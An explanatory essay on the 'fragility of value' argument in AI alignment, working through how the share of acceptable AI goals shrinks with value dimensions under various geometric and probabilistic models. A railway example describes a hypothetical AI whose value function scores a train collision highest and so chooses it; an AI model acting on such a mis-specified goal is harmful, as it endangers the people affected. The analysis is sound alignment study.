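# How the share of acceptable goals shrinks as the number of value dimensions grows

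## The claim and the geometric picture behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Human values have many dimensions, and one long-standing argument that alignment is hard holds that a goal must be right in every one of them to lead to a good future. If only a fraction of possible goals are right in one dimension, only a fraction of those are also right in a second. Each added dimension multiplies the share of acceptable goals by a number below one, so the share falls exponentially. An AI system that picked up its goals more or less at random would almost certainly end up with bad ones.

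The argument is easiest to examine as geometry, with goals as points in a space and the good goals as a region inside it.

### Goals as points

Suppose a goal can vary in only one respect, such as the weight it gives to novelty relative to repetition, measured from 0 to 1. Every possible goal is then a point on a line segment, called the goal space. Suppose also that people's own values sit at 0.5 and that a goal is good enough if it lies within 0.05 of them, a distance called the tolerance. The acceptable region then runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the middle tenth of the segment.

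Determining how large the acceptable region is requires a measure, a rule that assigns a size or a probability to each part of the goal space. The simplest is the uniform measure, which gives stretches of equal length equal weight. The acceptable share is the measure of the acceptable region divided by the measure of the whole space, here 10%.

A goal can also vary in a second respect, such as how much it matters that an achievement is real and not merely felt. A goal is then a pair of numbers, and the goal space is a square. With the same tolerance on both scales, the acceptable region is a small square in the middle with sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.01, so the acceptable share drops from 10% to 1%. Goals that are right in exactly one respect fill 18% of the square, and goals that are wrong in both fill the other 81%.

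The same picture applies with more value dimensions, which are the respects in which a goal can match or differ from the values it is meant to match. With n dimensions, the goal and those values are each a list of n coordinates, and the goal is acceptable if every coordinate is within the tolerance of its counterpart. If the accepted share of each dimension's range is p, the acceptable share of goals under the uniform measure is pⁿ.

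The fraction p depends on both the tolerance and where people's values sit on each scale. If their values sat at the end of each scale, a tolerance of 0.05 could extend only inwards, so p would be 5% and the share in two dimensions would be 0.25% instead of 1%.

Even a "uniform" measure involves a choice, because it is uniform only on a particular scale. If the target is at 0.9, the acceptable goals run from 0.85 to 0.95 and fill 10% of the segment. If every goal is then relabeled with the square of its coordinate, the same goals run from 0.7225 to 0.9025 and fill 18%.

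### Where the intuition comes from

The usual reference is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future not shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He asks the reader to imagine a mind that has nearly the whole specification of human value but lacks boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

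Two more cases follow the same pattern. One mind wants the feelings people enjoy but has no interest in whether the feelings refer to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. Another has every human value except the value of subjective experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this last mind is possible.)

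From these cases Yudkowsky concludes that there is "more than one dimension of human value" whose loss would empty the future of value. He adds a qualification that later retellings tend to drop: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". On his account some dimensions are critical and others may not be, so the argument could depend on far fewer dimensions than people care about.

The essay contains no volume calculation, although the word "dimension" suggests a geometric reading. Yudkowsky doesn't specify a number of dimensions, a tolerance or a measure. He does write that the "vast majority" of possible expected utility maximizers (agents that always take the action with the highest average score by their own goal) would mostly repeat the best option found so far. This claim about a share has no definite meaning without a way to count the maximizers. His case rests on the examples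 and on a long series of earlier posts about evolution and psychology. The geometric version is a reconstruction that makes precise what the examples suggest.

A related idea is that the space of possible minds is enormous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) describes the space as "huge enough to contain agents with almost any set of preferences". This implies that some possible minds have bad goals, but it doesn't establish what share of them do.

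The comparison that did most to establish this picture is with a telephone number. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to a person who is 90% similar to your friend. Unlike the boredom example, this one fits the model above directly. There are ten dimensions, each with ten possible values, only one of them acceptable. Someone dialling ten random digits would reach the friend once in ten billion tries on average. The 90 numbers that are wrong in exactly one digit (ten positions, nine wrong digits in each) all connect to strangers or to nobody. The comparison therefore implies both that the target is tiny and that a near miss is worth nothing. A goal space could have the first property without the second.

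A short forum exchange states the geometry more directly. One participant had suggested treating human and AI values as continuous distributions that can partly overlap, which seemed to make a rough match good enough. Another raised the curse of dimensionality, a general term for the ways familiar intuitions about distance and volume fail in spaces with many coordinates. He wrote that if values occupy a high-dimensional space, "off by a bit" could easily mean essentially no overlap.

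Small shifts along each axis can leave two cubes with almost no overlap when there are many axes. If two equal cubes start in the same position and one is shifted by a tenth of its width along every axis, the overlap is 81% of either cube in two dimensions, 35% in ten, and less than 0.003% in a hundred.

The first participant acknowledged the difficulty but didn't accept the conclusion. He replied that overlapping two continuous distributions is still nearly always easier than making two sets of discrete points coincide, and that how bad the problem is depends on how much error one tolerates. He was right that the tolerance matters. The figures for the cubes assume a shift of a tenth, and with a shift of a thousandth the overlap in a hundred dimensions would still be about 90%.

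### A random goal as a random program

There is one established definition of drawing a goal at random, in Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts. It uses computer programs rather than coordinates to specify utility functions, which are rules that assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A program U is drawn with probability weight 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that does the same job. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple goals are far more likely than complicated ones.

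Arbital then states the thesis of complexity of value: with very high probability, whichever reachable outcome scores highest under a random utility function has almost no goodness. "Random utility function" here does not mean the goal of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist somewhere. It also excludes functions that give each outcome an independent random score between 0 and 1, because no agent could effectively pursue a goal with no pattern.

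This measure can give a very different result from the uniform one. Suppose there are a hundred value dimensions and a tenth of each range is acceptable. Under the uniform measure, the acceptable share is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Picking out a tenth of a range takes about 3.3 bits, so a program that listed all hundred settings separately would need about 332 bits, and its weight would be about as small as the uniform share. But if a 50-bit rule generates all hundred settings, its weight is about one in 10¹⁵, which is still tiny but 85 orders of magnitude larger than the uniform share.

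Under a simplicity measure, the target is small because its shortest acceptable description is long. Additional dimensions matter only to the extent that they lengthen that description. This is why LessWrong ties the improbability of a good random goal to the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and cannot be compressed into a few rules. Someone who thinks a compact principle underlies most of human morality could accept a long list of value dimensions and still reject the conclusion.

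The simplicity measure also involves a free choice, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), a formal study of the problem, points out that a suitable choice of machine can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. Getting a usable number would require knowing which machine resembles a real training process.

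### The number of dimensions

The argument so far takes n as given, but no theorem determines it. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, and LessWrong reproduces his list. It includes life, consciousness, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and good reputation. Semicolons divide it into 18 entries, but counting every named good separately gives about 39. If a tenth of each range were acceptable and the dimensions were independent, the acceptable share would be one in 10¹⁸ with 18 dimensions and one in 10³⁹ with 39. This difference of 21 orders of magnitude comes only from how the items are grouped. The list also ends in "etc.", so neither count is complete.

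The same values can be divided up in many ways, which is a deeper problem than an unfinished list. An informal companion to the formal study, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), describes human value as a function of n attributes, each measuring the amount of some good in the world, and notes that many such divisions can represent the same value function. An attribute might be happiness, or the number of cats. It might also be the value function of one person, in which case n would be the population of the Earth.

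A related confusion arose in the forum exchange about overlap. One participant called an illustration one-dimensional because it showed a curve over a single variable. Another answered that the curve, treated as one object in a space of possible curves, has infinitely many dimensions. Both were correct, because they were counting different things. In part of their paper, Cross and colleagues use n in yet another sense, for the degrees of freedom of the physical world, such as the positions of its atoms. That number is astronomically large, but it describes states of the world rather than ways a goal can go wrong.

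So just saying that human values are "high-dimensional" establishes very little about the share of acceptable goals. The exponent has to be a count of separate conditions that a goal must meet, and we also need some reason to think that meeting one does not make it much easier to meet the others.

### Size, loss and aim

Discussions of fragile value often conflate three questions, which some notation helps to separate. Let V(g) be the value of the future that an AI system with goal g would bring about. Call a goal acceptable if V(g) reaches some chosen level, and let A be the region of all acceptable goals. Let P be the probability distribution over goals that a particular process, such as a training method, produces.

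The picture of the shrinking square addresses only the question of how large the acceptable region is, meaning the measure of A as a share of the whole goal space. It does not address the other two questions.

How much value is lost just outside A depends on how steeply V falls beyond the boundary. In the telephone example, V drops to zero at once. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace summarizes the traditional argument as claiming that most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless, a step she questions. In principle, a small error can cause either a large loss or a small one. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research outline, observes that putting a minus sign in front of a goal is nearly a one-bit change and yields the worst possible result. But if values behave like a smooth bowl-shaped function of their parameters, a small error in the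 parameters moves the optimum only a little.

A railway example from Cross and colleagues shows the abrupt kind of loss. Two trains approach a junction, and an AI system controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People score three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and score the fourth, which makes the trains collide, 0. The system gives the first three the same scores but gives the fourth a 1, so it will choose the collision despite having three quarters of the values right.

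The probability that a given process produces a goal in the acceptable region, P(A), equals the region's share of the space only if the process draws goals according to the measure used to define that share. William MacAskill has directed his criticism of the argument at this step from share to probability. A person who reads a ten-digit telephone number off a card reaches the right telephone almost every time, even though there are ten billion possible numbers. Training an AI system might resemble reading from a card, dialling at random, or something in between, and we cannot determine which from the volume of the region.

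Even a strong formal result can leave open how likely a bad outcome is. Cross and colleagues consider tests that require an AI system's value function to agree with the human one to within a set tolerance on all but a small fraction of cases. They prove that for any such test that allows some error, however strict, some value function passes and still leads to the worst outcome under strong enough optimisation. They construct this function by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the state people like least. They call the result "not particularly natural" and say that their theorem shows only that such functions exist. Estimating how often training would produce one would require a probability distribution over the functions that pass the test, which their model does not include.

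## A separate limit on each value: why the acceptable share falls exponentially

If a goal must stay within a separate limit on every value dimension, the acceptable region is a box. Each side of the box covers a share p of one dimension's range, so the box fills pⁿ of an n-dimensional goal space. For a given p, this share doesn't depend on where the box sits.

The same formula comes from checking a random goal one dimension at a time. A share p of goals passes the first check. Under the uniform measure a goal's first coordinate carries no information about its second, so a share p of the remaining goals passes the second check, which leaves p². After n checks, pⁿ remain. This reasoning assumes that the coordinates are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others. It also assumes that a failure in one dimension rules a goal out, however well it does elsewhere.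 (A single limit on the total error would produce a ball instead of a box.)

Under these assumptions, the acceptable shares are:

| Accepted share p of each range | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |

The acceptable share falls exponentially in every row, but it can still be large when p is close to 1. With p = 0.99, ten dimensions leave 90% of the space acceptable, and it takes 69 dimensions to halve the share, compared with about seven at p = 0.9. With a hundred dimensions, moving p from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the acceptable share by about 14,000. Two people could therefore agree that there are a hundred dimensions and that each must be "about right", and still disagree greatly about how much of the space is acceptable.

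Much of the shrinkage comes from requiring a goal to be within tolerance on every dimension. With p = 0.9 and a hundred dimensions, a random goal is within tolerance on 90 of them on average, but only about one goal in 38,000 is within tolerance on all of them. If at least 95 were enough, about 5.8% of goals would qualify.

### How loose the limits must be

To keep the acceptable share constant as dimensions are added, p has to move towards 1. If p = 1 − c/n for some constant c, the share is (1 − c/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−c) as n grows. Here c equals n(1 − p), the average number of dimensions in which a random goal is out of tolerance. The share therefore stays constant when this average stays constant.

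For half of random goals to be acceptable, c must be ln 2, or about 0.69 errors per goal. That means p must be about 0.933 with ten dimensions, 0.993 with a hundred, and 0.9993 with a thousand. If the target sits in the middle of each scale, p = 0.993 means that a goal fails on a dimension only in the outermost 0.35% at either end, which is barely a requirement. Even for 1% of goals to be acceptable, p must be about 0.955 with a hundred dimensions.

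So if a hundred values each exclude a noticeable part of their range, and the dimensions are independent, the acceptable share of goals is very small. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny either that so many values exclude much or that the dimensions are independent.

### Unequal tolerances

Real values are unlikely to have equal tolerances. If a share pᵢ of dimension i's range is acceptable, the acceptable share of the whole space is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This equals Gⁿ, where G is the geometric mean of the pᵢ (the nth root of their product).

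Using the ordinary average of the pᵢ can greatly overstate the acceptable share. Suppose that a tenth of the range is acceptable on each of ten dimensions and 99.9% on each of ninety others. The average pᵢ is about 0.91, which gives 0.00007 when raised to the hundredth power. The actual share is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly 800,000 times smaller, because the geometric mean is only 0.79. For a given average, the share is largest when all the tolerances are equal.

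The ninety loose dimensions barely change the share in this example, which would be 10⁻¹⁰ without them instead of 9 × 10⁻¹¹. On a logarithmic scale, each dimension contributes −ln pᵢ to the shrinkage, so one dimension with a pᵢ of 0.1 contributes as much as 2,300 dimensions with a pᵢ of 0.999. This gives some precision to Yudkowsky's remark that not every blow shatters all value. If only ten of a hundred values are critical, the exponent is close to ten.

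The acceptable share can stay above zero even if the list of values is endless. Suppose the first dimension excludes a quarter of its range, the second a ninth, the third a sixteenth, and so on, with the kth excluding 1/(k + 1)². After n dimensions the share is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which keeps falling as n grows but stays above one half.

### Shared factors

Whether values are independent depends on the measure over goals, not on the list of values. Honesty and kindness are different, but a process that produces honest goals might also tend to produce kind ones.

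If the checks are not independent, the acceptable share is still a product of chances, but each is now the chance that a goal passes one check given that it has passed all the earlier ones. If these conditional chances stay below some fixed number less than one, the share falls exponentially. If they climb towards one, it can fall much more slowly, or stop falling.

Exact duplication is the simplest case. Suppose a goal has a hundred coordinates, made up of twenty copies of each of five underlying factors. A goal that passes the check on one copy also passes on the other nineteen. If p = 0.1, the acceptable share is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

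Coordinates can also be different mixtures of the same factors. Suppose that only two factors vary and every coordinate is a weighted sum of them. Each limit then confines the goal to a strip of the plane. Two equally tight limits at right angles leave a square, and further limits of the same width in other directions trim its corners. If the directions are evenly spaced, the region approaches a circle as limits are added, so even infinitely many limits remove only about 21% of the square. Halving the tolerance divides the area by four, whether there are two coordinates or a thousand. With k factors, it divides the volume by 2ᵏ, so the exponent in this scaling is the number of factors, k, rather than the number of coordinates, n.

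This result assumes that some combination of the factors produces an acceptable goal. If matching human values requires a hundred separate settings and a process can vary only five factors, the goals it can produce form a thin slice of the goal space. That slice may miss the acceptable region entirely, in which case the acceptable share is zero and having fewer factors has made things worse.

### A hundred correlated scores

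Most dimensions that depend on each other are not exact duplicates. The standard model for this weaker dependence gives each dimension a score that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, describes how closely two scores move together. Suppose for now that higher is always better and that a goal passes a check if its score exceeds the mean, so that p is one half for each check.

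With independent scores, the chance of passing a hundred checks is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 1/2, the chance of passing n checks is 1/(n + 1), which is about 1% for a hundred checks.

To prove this, write each score as V + εᵢ, where V is shared by all the scores and εᵢ is specific to score i. Let V and the εᵢ be independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Half of each score's variance then comes from V, so any two scores have a correlation of 1/2. Score i is above its mean when εᵢ is greater than −V, so all n scores are above their means when −V is lower than every εᵢ. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, −V and the εᵢ are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability that all n scores are above their means is 1/(n + 1).

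*Absorption Probabilities for Gaussian Polytopes, and Regular Spherical Simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) lists both values, 2⁻ⁿ at zero correlation and 1/(n + 1) at correlation 1/2, and notes that the geometer Schläfli already knew them. A tutorial from the statistical software company SAS, *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities*, has closed formulas for two and three scores. At correlation 1/2 they give 1/3 and 1/4, which match 1/(n + 1). For the three-score formula, *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) cites equation 8.2.7 of Tong (1990), a standard text on the multivariate normal distribution.

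One shared factor makes so much difference because a high V raises every score at once. A goal that has passed 99 checks very probably has a high V, so it passes the hundredth with probability 100/101, whereas under independence that probability would still be one half. Ruben, in *An Asymptotic Expansion for a Class of Multivariate Normal Integrals*, connects the same calculation with the design of psychological tests, where V might be a general ability that helps with every question. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, uses this one-factor model for the chance that every borrower in a portfolio defaults, and proves that the chance equals pⁿ at zero correlation and rises steadily with the correlation.

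Any positive correlation between the scores, even one below 1/2, is enough to remove the exponential decline. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, prove that for a positive correlation ρ the chance that all n scores exceed their means falls roughly as a power of n, n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. At a correlation of 1/2, going from 100 scores to 200 roughly halves the chance, whereas under independence it squares it. The passing mark doesn't have to be the mean either. Rinott and Rotar (2001), in *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions*, evaluate the same kind of one-sided probability for large n with any common limit.

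Correlation between the scores slows the decline, but the acceptable share can still become small. For a hundred scores, numerical integration of the one-factor model puts the chance that all of them pass at about 11% for a correlation of 0.8, one in 52,000 for 0.2, and one in 47 million for 0.1. Even the last is more than twenty orders of magnitude above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance when the scores are independent.

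Correlations between actual values would probably be uneven, but some of these results also work as bounds. *Orderings of weakly correlated random variables, and prime number races* (2015) uses Slepian's lemma to show that, if no pair of scores has a correlation above some level, the joint chance is at most what it would be if every pair had exactly that level. So if no two of a hundred values correlate above 0.2, the chance that all of them exceed their means is at most about one in 52,000. *Positively Correlated Normal Variables are Associated* (Pitt, 1982) proves a property of normal variables with no negative correlations, which implies that the joint chance is at least the product of the separate chances. A lemma in *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) covers scores with unequal passing marks and unequal amounts of private variation, using the same method of holding the shared factor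 constant, multiplying the separate chances, and averaging over the factor.

Even a weak negative correlation between scores can make it impossible for all of them to exceed their means. Suppose that each score measures the resources an AI system would devote to one value, and that the total is constant. The scores can't all exceed their means, because their sum would then exceed the total. If the n scores are equally correlated, a constant total implies a correlation of −1/(n − 1) between any two, and the formula of Kabluchko and Zaporozhets then gives a chance of exactly zero that all of them exceed their means. With a hundred values, that correlation is only about −0.01, which would be hard to notice by looking at the values in pairs.

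### Limits on both sides

The result 1/(n + 1) depends on the assumption that higher is always better. A goal that must match human values can give novelty too much weight as well as too little. A shared factor then helps much less, because raising it far enough to correct the low scores pushes other scores past their upper limits.

Suppose that a score passes only if it lies in the middle half of its distribution, so that p is again one half, and that the correlation is still 1/2. Each score is now most likely to pass when the shared factor is zero, and even then its private part stays within the limits only 66% of the time. The chance of passing n checks is therefore at most 0.66ⁿ, which still falls exponentially, though more slowly than 0.5ⁿ.

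The following table compares the chances of passing every check when each check alone has a p of one half:

| Number of scores | Independent | Correlation 1/2, one-sided limits | Correlation 1/2, two-sided limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.091 | 0.0054 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0099 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.0010 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸² |

Looser limits narrow the gap but don't close it. If each of a hundred scores passes 90% of the time, all of them pass 0.0027% of the time when the scores are independent. With a correlation of 1/2, that rises to about 26% for one-sided limits and 3.5% for two-sided ones. Stronger correlation also helps. In the middle-half example, increasing the correlation from 1/2 to 0.9 raises the base from 0.66 to 0.967.

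For normal scores with limits placed symmetrically around the mean, the chance of meeting every limit is at least as high as it would be if the scores were independent, whether the correlation is positive or negative. This follows from the Gaussian correlation inequality. It isn't guaranteed if the target is off-centre. For example, if two scores tend to rise and fall together, but the target needs one to be well above its mean and the other well below, their correlation makes a match less likely.

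So far the shared factor has moved all the scores in the same direction, but it could instead change the size of the errors. Suppose a process copies the target carefully one time in ten, and then gets each dimension right with probability 0.9999. The other nine times, each dimension is right with probability one half. Over all runs, each dimension is right about 55% of the time. Multiplying that rate across a hundred dimensions gives 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, but the actual chance of getting all hundred right is 9.9%, nearly all of it from the careful runs. Two-sided limits make no difference here, because an accurate copy falls inside them.

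The one-sided formula would therefore be too optimistic for a process whose errors only tend to go in the same direction, and the two-sided formula would be too pessimistic for a process that is sometimes accurate on every dimension at once. Knowing the exact average accuracy on each dimension is not enough to tell these cases apart.

### The number of independent constraints

We can compare these cases by their effective dimension, which is the number of independent checks with the same p that would give the same share. It equals the logarithm of the share divided by the logarithm of p. For a hundred scores with a correlation of 1/2 and a p of 1/2, the effective dimension is about 63 if the limits are two-sided and less than seven if they are one-sided. For a thousand scores, the figures are about 605 and ten. The effective dimension therefore grows in proportion to the number of scores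 when the limits are two-sided, but hardly grows when they are one-sided.

Correlation between dimensions changes how much the length of a list matters. Frankena's list, for example, has 18 or 39 entries, depending on how they are counted. If half of each range is acceptable and the dimensions are independent, the acceptable share is about two million times smaller with 39 entries than with 18. If the entries are one-sided scores with a correlation of 1/2, the shares are 1/40 and 1/19, so the longer count reduces the share by only about half.

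*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, argues that human values have a low effective dimension because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of narrow channels. It uses an existing bound on how many demonstrations are enough to learn what an expert is trying to achieve. The bound is about 20 billion demonstrations with a thousand dimensions, and about 200 times lower with ten. The post claims confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. The bound depends only mildly on dimension compared with the acceptable share, since going from ten dimensions to a thousand would raise that share to its hundredth power.

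Some of the evidence for low dimension comes from language models. The post cites an experiment in which four components, which accounted for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of training a model on human preferences. A commenter adds that a few directions in a model's internal activity seem to control whether it behaves badly across unrelated subjects such as programming and medical advice.

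Another commenter objects that such a direction only indicates where something falls on a scale of goodness that the model has already learned. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. This seems right, and it limits what the experiments can establish about the size of the target. They show that a few directions are enough to steer a model that already represents human values in detail, but learning that representation could have taken many more constraints.

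The first commenter also guesses that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people judge actions. Even if that is true, the leftover variation can dominate when the tolerance is tight. Suppose that a hundred coordinates are normally distributed and that ten shared factors explain 95% of the variance of each, with the remaining 5% independent. If the tolerance is one standard deviation, the leftover part almost never matters, and the ten factors determine the share. If the tolerance is a tenth of a standard deviation, then even with all ten factors exactly right, the leftover part of each coordinate stays within the limits only about 35% of the time, so the acceptable share is below one in 10⁴⁶. The effective number of dimensions therefore rises from about ten to many more as the tolerance tightens.

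To work out an exponent for human values, we would therefore need to know which limits a goal could still break after meeting all the others, and how often it would break them at the tolerance that matters. A list of values doesn't provide either piece of information.

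## One limit on the combined result: distance, averages and products

The acceptable region is a box only if every value dimension has its own limit. If there is instead a single limit on the combined result, good scores in some dimensions can make up for bad scores in others. How much they can make up for depends on the rule that combines the scores.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, give an example with six scores between 0 and 1: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 and their product is 0.021. With a passing mark of 0.5, this future passes on its average and fails badly on its product. It also fails if the mark applies to the lowest score, which is the rule that produces a box. (These scores describe a future rather than a goal, but we can assign them to the goal that would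 bring that future about.)

Suppose there are two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the passing mark is again 0.5. If the lower score must reach the mark, the acceptable region is a square that fills 25% of the goal space. If the average must reach it, the region is everything on one side of a straight line, which is 50% of the space. In more dimensions, it is everything on one side of a flat boundary, called a half-space. If the product must reach the mark, the boundary is a curve and the region fills only about 15% of the space. A limit on the total squared error gives a disc around the target, or a ball in more dimensions.

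For the same passing mark, the product is stricter than the minimum, which is stricter than the average. No score exceeds 1, so a product of at least 0.5 requires every score to be at least 0.5, and the average is then at least 0.5 too.

### Total error

Suppose that each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, that the target is at 0 in every dimension, and that a goal is acceptable if its squared errors add up to no more than r². The acceptable region is then an n-dimensional ball of radius r, with volume

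π^(n/2) rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1).

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and for even n the denominator is (n/2)!. The largest ball that fits inside the goal space has a radius of 1, and the space has a volume of 2ⁿ. The ball fills 78.5% of the space in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of it in a hundred. This share falls faster than exponentially because of the factorial.

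Much of this decline occurs because the standard gets stricter as dimensions are added. With a radius of 1, the squared errors can add up to at most 1, however many dimensions there are. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) can therefore be at most 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.32 in ten and 0.1 in a hundred. A goal that is off by 0.2 in every dimension is acceptable with ten dimensions but not with a hundred.

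A fairer comparison holds the permitted root-mean-square error fixed at δ. The radius is then δ√n, and once it exceeds 1 the ball extends beyond the cube, so the volume formula no longer gives the acceptable share. We can use averages instead. If a coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, its square has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. The average of n independent squares has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about 0.3/√n. So with many dimensions, almost every goal has a root-mean-square error close to 1/√3, about 0.577.

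This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of a well-behaved function of many independent coordinates to stay close to its typical value. It makes 1/√3 a sharp threshold. If δ is above it, the acceptable share tends to 1 as dimensions are added, and if δ is below it, the share falls exponentially. The table compares fixed values of δ with the largest ball that fits and with a box:

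| Limit on the error | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors add up to at most 1 | 0.0025 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁸⁷ |
| Every error at most 0.5 (box) | 0.00098 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| Root-mean-square error at most 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.002 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Root-mean-square error at most 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.998 |

In a hundred dimensions, replacing the box with a limit of 0.5 on the root-mean-square error increases the acceptable share by 27 orders of magnitude, only because small errors can now offset large ones.

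A goal chosen without reference to the target would have a root-mean-square error of 0.577. The limit of 0.6 in the last row is looser than that, which is the only reason the target stays large in any number of dimensions. Any fixed standard stricter than chance makes the share of acceptable goals fall exponentially as dimensions are added, though the fall can be slow if the standard is only slightly stricter.

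The threshold also depends on where the target is. It equals the square root of the sum of 1/3 and the target's average squared coordinate. For a target in a corner of the cube, the threshold is about 1.15, which is higher than for a target at the center because random goals are further from a corner.

### Average scores

Suppose a goal gets an independent, uniform score between 0 and 1 in each dimension, and only the average matters. The share of goals with an average above 0.5 is then exactly one half, whatever the number of dimensions. This follows by symmetry, because replacing every score x with 1 − x turns each goal with an average above 0.5 into one with an average below 0.5.

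If the average score must exceed 0.9, the acceptable share is 10% in one dimension, 2% in two, 0.026% in five, and one in 3.6 million in ten. In a hundred dimensions it is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which is still 42 orders of magnitude larger than the share if every score had to exceed 0.9.

The general result behind this is Cramér's theorem, which belongs to the theory of large deviations, the study of how quickly unusual averages become rare. Let X be one score, and let M(θ) be the mean of e^(θX) for some positive number θ. If n scores have an average of at least a, then e raised to θ times their sum is at least e^(θna). The mean of that quantity is M(θ)ⁿ, because the scores are independent. The probability of such an average therefore can't exceed M(θ)ⁿ/e^(θna), since otherwise these cases alone would push the mean above M(θ)ⁿ. Choosing the θ that makes this limit as small as possible gives

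P(average ≥ a) ≤ e^(−n I(a)), where I(a) is the largest value of θa − ln M(θ).

By Cramér's theorem, this is the true exponential rate for marks above the mean, not just an upper limit. For uniform scores, M(θ) is (e^θ − 1)/θ. With a mark of 0.9, I is about 1.30, so each extra dimension eventually multiplies the share by about 0.27. With a mark of 0.6, I is only about 0.06 and the multiplier is 0.94, but still only one goal in 4,000 is acceptable in a hundred dimensions. Applying the theorem to squared errors gives the exponential decline below 1/√3.

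If the mark is below the mean, adding dimensions raises the share of goals that pass. With a mark of 0.4, 60% of goals pass in one dimension and 99.97% pass in a hundred. So under an averaging rule, knowing the number of dimensions isn't enough to tell whether acceptable goals are rare. We also need to know whether an ordinary goal scores above the mark.

Unequal weights can greatly reduce the effective dimension. If one of a hundred scores carries half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, those 99 nearly always average about 0.5. The weighted average is then above 0.6 whenever the heavy score is above about 0.7, so about 30% of goals pass, compared with one in 4,000 under equal weights.

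### Products of scores

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several largely independent factors. They reject averaging because they think a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, even if nobody living in it notices. For example, its people might be wrong about what wellbeing consists of, or deny moral standing to digital minds that deserve it.

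In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor is an independent, uniform score between 0 and 1. The expected average of n scores is always 0.5, but their expected product is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With five factors, the product has a mean of about 0.03, a 75th percentile of 0.034, and a 99.9th percentile of about 0.48. Three quarters of futures therefore achieve less than 4% of the maximum. The median, which they don't give, is about 0.009.

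Logarithms turn the product into a sum and give the acceptable share exactly. The negative logarithm of a uniform score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The product is at least t when n of these add up to no more than L = ln(1/t). Their sum follows a gamma distribution, so the acceptable share is

t × (Lⁿ/n! + Lⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! + …).

When n is large, this is close to the first term, t × Lⁿ/n!. Since n! eventually outgrows any exponential, the share falls faster than exponentially for every fixed t. With a passing mark of 0.5, the three rules for scores compare as follows:

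| Rule | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at least 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum at least 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Product at least 0.5 | 0.08% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵ |

As with the ball of radius 1, part of this decline occurs because the standard tightens as dimensions are added. A product of 0.5 requires the geometric mean of the scores to be 0.87 with five factors and 0.993 with a hundred. If we instead require a geometric mean of at least 0.5, 27% of futures pass with five factors and about 0.03% with a hundred. That decline is only exponential. The required mean again has a threshold, here 1/e (about 0.37), below which the share tends to 1 as dimensions are added.

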